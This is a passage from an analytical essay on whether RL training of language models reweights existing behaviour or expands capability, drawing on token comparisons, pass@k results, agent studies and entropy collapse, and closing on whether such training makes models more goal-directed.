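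The reply is good and applies to any calculation based on the exact text of an answer. How much it helps depends on how many choices are decisive and how many alternatives would work at each, neither of which can be determined by counting changed tokens. There is also some evidence that fewer wordings are equivalent for the model than for a human reader. In the reverse swaps in *Sparse but Critical*, base-model tokens that looked interchangeable with the RL model's still led to wrong answers.

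Perplexity, which Yue and colleagues used as evidence for the reweighting view, has the same limitation. A 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.22 has a probability of about $10^{-86}$. The base model's own answers are about as improbable word for word, so this low probability doesn't show that the base model couldn't produce the answer either. Perplexity shows only that the tokens were plausible on average.

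Repeated sampling avoids the problem because it counts every wording that reaches the right answer. On standard mathematics benchmarks, base models given hundreds of attempts solve most of the problems that their RL-trained versions solve. The reweighting view is largely right for those problems, but the evidence for it comes from repeated sampling, not from the sparsity of token changes. On a few other tasks, such as the BoxNet planning puzzles, the RL model kept a clear lead after thousands of attempts, which the token comparisons would not have predicted.

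### What a comparison on shared text leaves out

Comparing the base model and the RL model on the same text doesn't show how each behaves when it generates its own. Suppose the RL model often stops to check its work and the base model rarely does. Once a check has begun, the base model may favor nearly all the same tokens as the RL model, but that doesn't show how often it would start a check or how well it would continue from text it had written itself.

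Small shifts also add up, because the KL divergence between whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each position. If 8,300 positions in a 10,000-token answer each contribute 0.001 nats, which is far too little to count as a change, together they contribute 8.3 nats. An answer would then typically be about 4,000 times as probable under the RL model as under the base model, even without counting the positions where the models clearly disagree.

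For mathematics, the swap experiments suggest that most of these tiny shifts don't matter much, since mixtures that left them out still came close to the RL model's accuracy. But that finding comes from answers the model writes in one go. Small differences could matter more when a model acts in many steps and each action changes what it sees next.

### Agents that act in many steps

An agent issues a command or calls a tool, reads the result and then decides what to do next. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared agents before and after reinforcement learning and found that the models differed much more over whole runs than in single actions. On command-line tasks, the starting model gave the RL model's actions an average log-probability of −12.2, not far from the −10.25 it gave its own. Over whole successful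 runs, though, the log-probability of the RL model's text was about 228 nats higher under the RL model than under the starting model, a factor of about $10^{99}$ in probability.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the model more reliable at combining plausible actions into long runs, much as in the 20-choice example. But the figure of 228 includes the model's written reasoning, which the comparison of actions leaves out. The same measure was also +26 nats for the starting model's own successful runs, which is too high. If those runs came from the starting model's unmodified probabilities, the average couldn't exceed the logarithm of the ratio between the two success rates, which is about 3 nats if the starting model succeeds once in 20 attempts. Perhaps the sampler used a lower temperature or cut off unlikely tokens, either of which would make the text look more like the output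 of a more confident model. The figure of $10^{99}$ also describes exact wordings, so it can't show that the starting model couldn't do the tasks.

Success rates are a better test. The table shows the share of tasks Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts, before and after GRPO. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns the agent could take.

| Task | Quarter of the turns, before RL | Quarter of the turns, after RL | All turns, before RL | All turns, after RL |
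|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (a grid game) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL (function calls) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

With all turns available, the RL model kept its lead over the base model as the number of attempts grew. In much of the mathematics literature, the base model eventually catches up. The RL model's lead disappeared when only a quarter of the turns were available.

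The RL model's individual decisions were no better on average than the starting model's. Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situations, drew 16 actions from each and scored them. The RL model's actions were better in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in DeepCoder-MT. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. When both models continued from the same mistakes, the RL model finished 51.3% of the FrozenLake tasks and the starting model finished 38.6%. In DeepCoder-MT, the RL model finished 38.5% and the starting model 22.9%.

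The scoring may undervalue the RL model's ordinary actions. In FrozenLake, an action's score depends on how well a perfect player would do afterwards, but neither model plays perfectly. In DeepCoder-MT, the score depends on how many tests the code passes at that step, so a rough first draft scores badly even if it helps the agent find a bug. Still, the results show that comparing single decisions in shared situations can miss an improvement in whole runs, because the improvement appears mainly after errors and late in a run, and averaging over all situations hides it.

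### Expansion by reweighting

Zhai and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest questions require two searches in sequence because the second query depends on the result of the first. For example, a question might ask for the nationality of a film's director without naming the director. The starting model and the RL model each got 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five searches per attempt. The starting model solved 77 questions and the RL model solved 81. The RL model solved five questions that the starting model didn't, and failed one that the starting model solved.

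If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The split was again five to one on a second set of questions, where the two searches don't depend on each other. The combined split of ten to two is harder to attribute to chance (about 4%), but it comes from a small number of questions and one model. The RL model was slightly less accurate on a single attempt at the sequential questions (33.5% against 36.3%). If RL had only made the model more reliable at what it could already do, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

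Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do by reweighting strategies it already had. These claims are compatible because expansion here refers to what the model can do within 64 attempts, which can increase when existing strategies become more likely. In the 20-choice example, training only makes existing candidates more likely, yet a solution that was out of reach becomes common.

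The evidence that no new strategies appeared is weak. On average, the starting model produced 40 different sequences of searches in its 64 attempts at a question, and the RL model produced 45. Of the RL model's sequences, 84% were absent from the starting model's attempts. But a second batch of 64 attempts from the starting model would probably contain many unseen sequences too, and without that comparison we can't tell from the 84% whether training added new strategies.

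The same study suggests that learning from the model's own attempts matters. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems, with solutions built from expert annotations, lowered the number of sequential questions solved from 77 to 73. It also cut the number of different search sequences to about 15 per question.

### Gains at the edge of the model's ability

Another argument for the reweighting view is that RLVR needs correct answers to learn from. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) point out that training on correct answers can't make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce them. Akgül and colleagues cite this as a proven result, but it is a remark in the paper's introduction. Davis and Recht instead prove that several popular algorithms each push up some increasing function of the probability of a correct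 answer. For an idealized version of GRPO with very large groups, the function is proportional to $\arcsin\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the probability of solving the problem.

The formula makes the remark more precise. Let $g_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over correct answers, and $g_-$ the average over wrong ones. The expected GRPO update for one problem is then

$$\nabla\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{s} = \frac{\nabla s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}} = \sqrt{s(1-s)}\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

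The factor in front is 0.5 when the model solves the problem half the time, 0.1 at a success rate of 1% and 0.001 at one in a million. It reaches zero only at a success rate of exactly 0 or 1. The practical limit comes from sampling, because at one in a million almost no group of answers contains a success. Which problems the model can learn from therefore depends on how many answers the trainer can sample, as well as on the model.

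The requirement also applies to the training problems as a whole. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, success on some can raise its chance of solving others it has never solved. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with a 100-million-parameter model, small enough that they could control everything it had seen. They pretrained it on synthetic word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

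RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems within the pretraining range. But training on harder problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the pretrained model had scored close to zero. The gain was as large as 42 percentage points when the difficulty was well chosen.

A related experiment varied the share of pretraining text that set the arithmetic in a second kind of story. When the share was zero or 0.1%, RL failed to transfer the skill to that kind of story. When it was 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples of that kind were all the simplest, two-operation problems.

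Both sides can cite these results. The model needed the basic operations before RL could build on them, as the reweighting view predicts. But pass@128 rose on problems that the pretrained model almost never solved, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a true gain in capability. They also suggest that earlier studies disagreed because RL can add little on benchmarks that pretraining already covers well. However, these results come from a 100-million-parameter model doing synthetic arithmetic, and they may not hold for a large model trained on much of the internet, whose developers may not know which skills it has practiced.

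### What entropy collapse adds

A fall in policy entropy doesn't show whether training reweighted existing behavior or taught the model something new. Entropy falls when a model puts more probability on outputs that were already likely, but it would also fall if the model learned a new method and used it reliably.

Entropy collapse affects what training can discover. Suppose the first step of an unusual method has a probability of 0.02, and the trainer samples 80 answers to a problem over the whole run. The step then has an 80% chance of appearing at least once. If its probability drops to 0.0002 early in training, that chance falls to 1.6%, and a reward can't reinforce a step that never appears. When a run with collapsed entropy produces no new behavior, the training recipe may be the cause.

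Yue and colleagues name weak exploration and the lack of interaction with an environment as possible reasons for their result. When they sampled 32 answers per problem instead of 8 during training, coverage improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the RL model when both were given enough attempts. Adding a KL penalty, which holds the model closer to its starting point, left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, so it didn't preserve the model's range of solutions.

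Agent training gives a clearer example of a limit caused by the training recipe. Zhu and colleagues found that the RL agents they tested did poorly when given few turns. They then varied the turn limit during training and kept the reward the same. After this training, Qwen3-4B solved 37.6% of FrozenLake tasks and 38.1% of DeepCoder-MT tasks with a quarter of the turns, more than the starting model on both.

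Better exploration doesn't guarantee new solutions either. ProRL included several measures against entropy collapse, but Wu and colleagues still found that the trained model lost more solutions than it gained. The training recipe clearly matters, but we can't infer from one recipe's failure what a better one would achieve.

### How far the evidence reaches

The token-level evidence for the reweighting view comes mostly from open models with up to 32 billion parameters that were trained and tested on mathematics and write a single answer without using tools. Base models have likely seen more relevant text for mathematics than for other domains, so RL likely has the least room to add something there. The lasting gains over the starting model come mainly from planning puzzles, synthetic tasks and tool use.

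Many of the runs were also short, and some ended while the trained model's predictions were still moving away from the base model's. The percentages may therefore not hold for training that lasts many times as long.

The two agent studies begin to cover tool use, but their token-level evidence is limited. Zhai and colleagues measured how surprising the RL agent's successful runs were to the starting model, and found 0.73 nats per token for search queries and 1.12 for reasoning. They infer that RL mainly changed how the agent reasons about what it finds, but reasoning may be harder to predict than a short query in any model's text, including the starting model's own. They also combined one model's searches with the other's final reasoning, which gives a different impression. The differences were one or two percentage points, within the noise, and slightly favored the RL model's searches.

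### Does the training make models more goal-directed?

A system is goal-directed, in the everyday sense, to the extent that it keeps working toward an outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way. Even if RLVR only reweights existing behavior, it can make a model more goal-directed by turning a rare disposition into the usual one. A model that tries another approach after 5% of its failed commands has the same options as one that does so after 95%, but only the second is persistent. The better recovery from errors that Zhu and colleagues measured is a change of this kind, at least in behavior, and it appeared without any general improvement in single actions.

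The share of tokens that training changes does not measure how persistent a model is or what causes its persistence. A higher probability of writing "Wait" after a mistake could come from a fixed habit of phrasing or from an internal estimate of how the solution is going, and a count of changed tokens would not distinguish the two.

The small size of the weight change doesn't settle the question either. Akgül and colleagues infer from the success of their smallest adapter, which has 688,000 parameters, that nearly all of the correction can sit in the "output layer" and that the base model already attends to mostly the right evidence. But the adapter modifies the attention mechanism's output matrix, which is present in every layer, and its size matches one small adapter in each of the model's 28 layers. A change to an early layer alters the input to all later layers, so the adapter could affect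 how the model tracks its progress as well as which word it writes. Testing this would require measurements inside the model, such as whether it represents the state of its solution differently after training and whether altering that representation changes what it does next.
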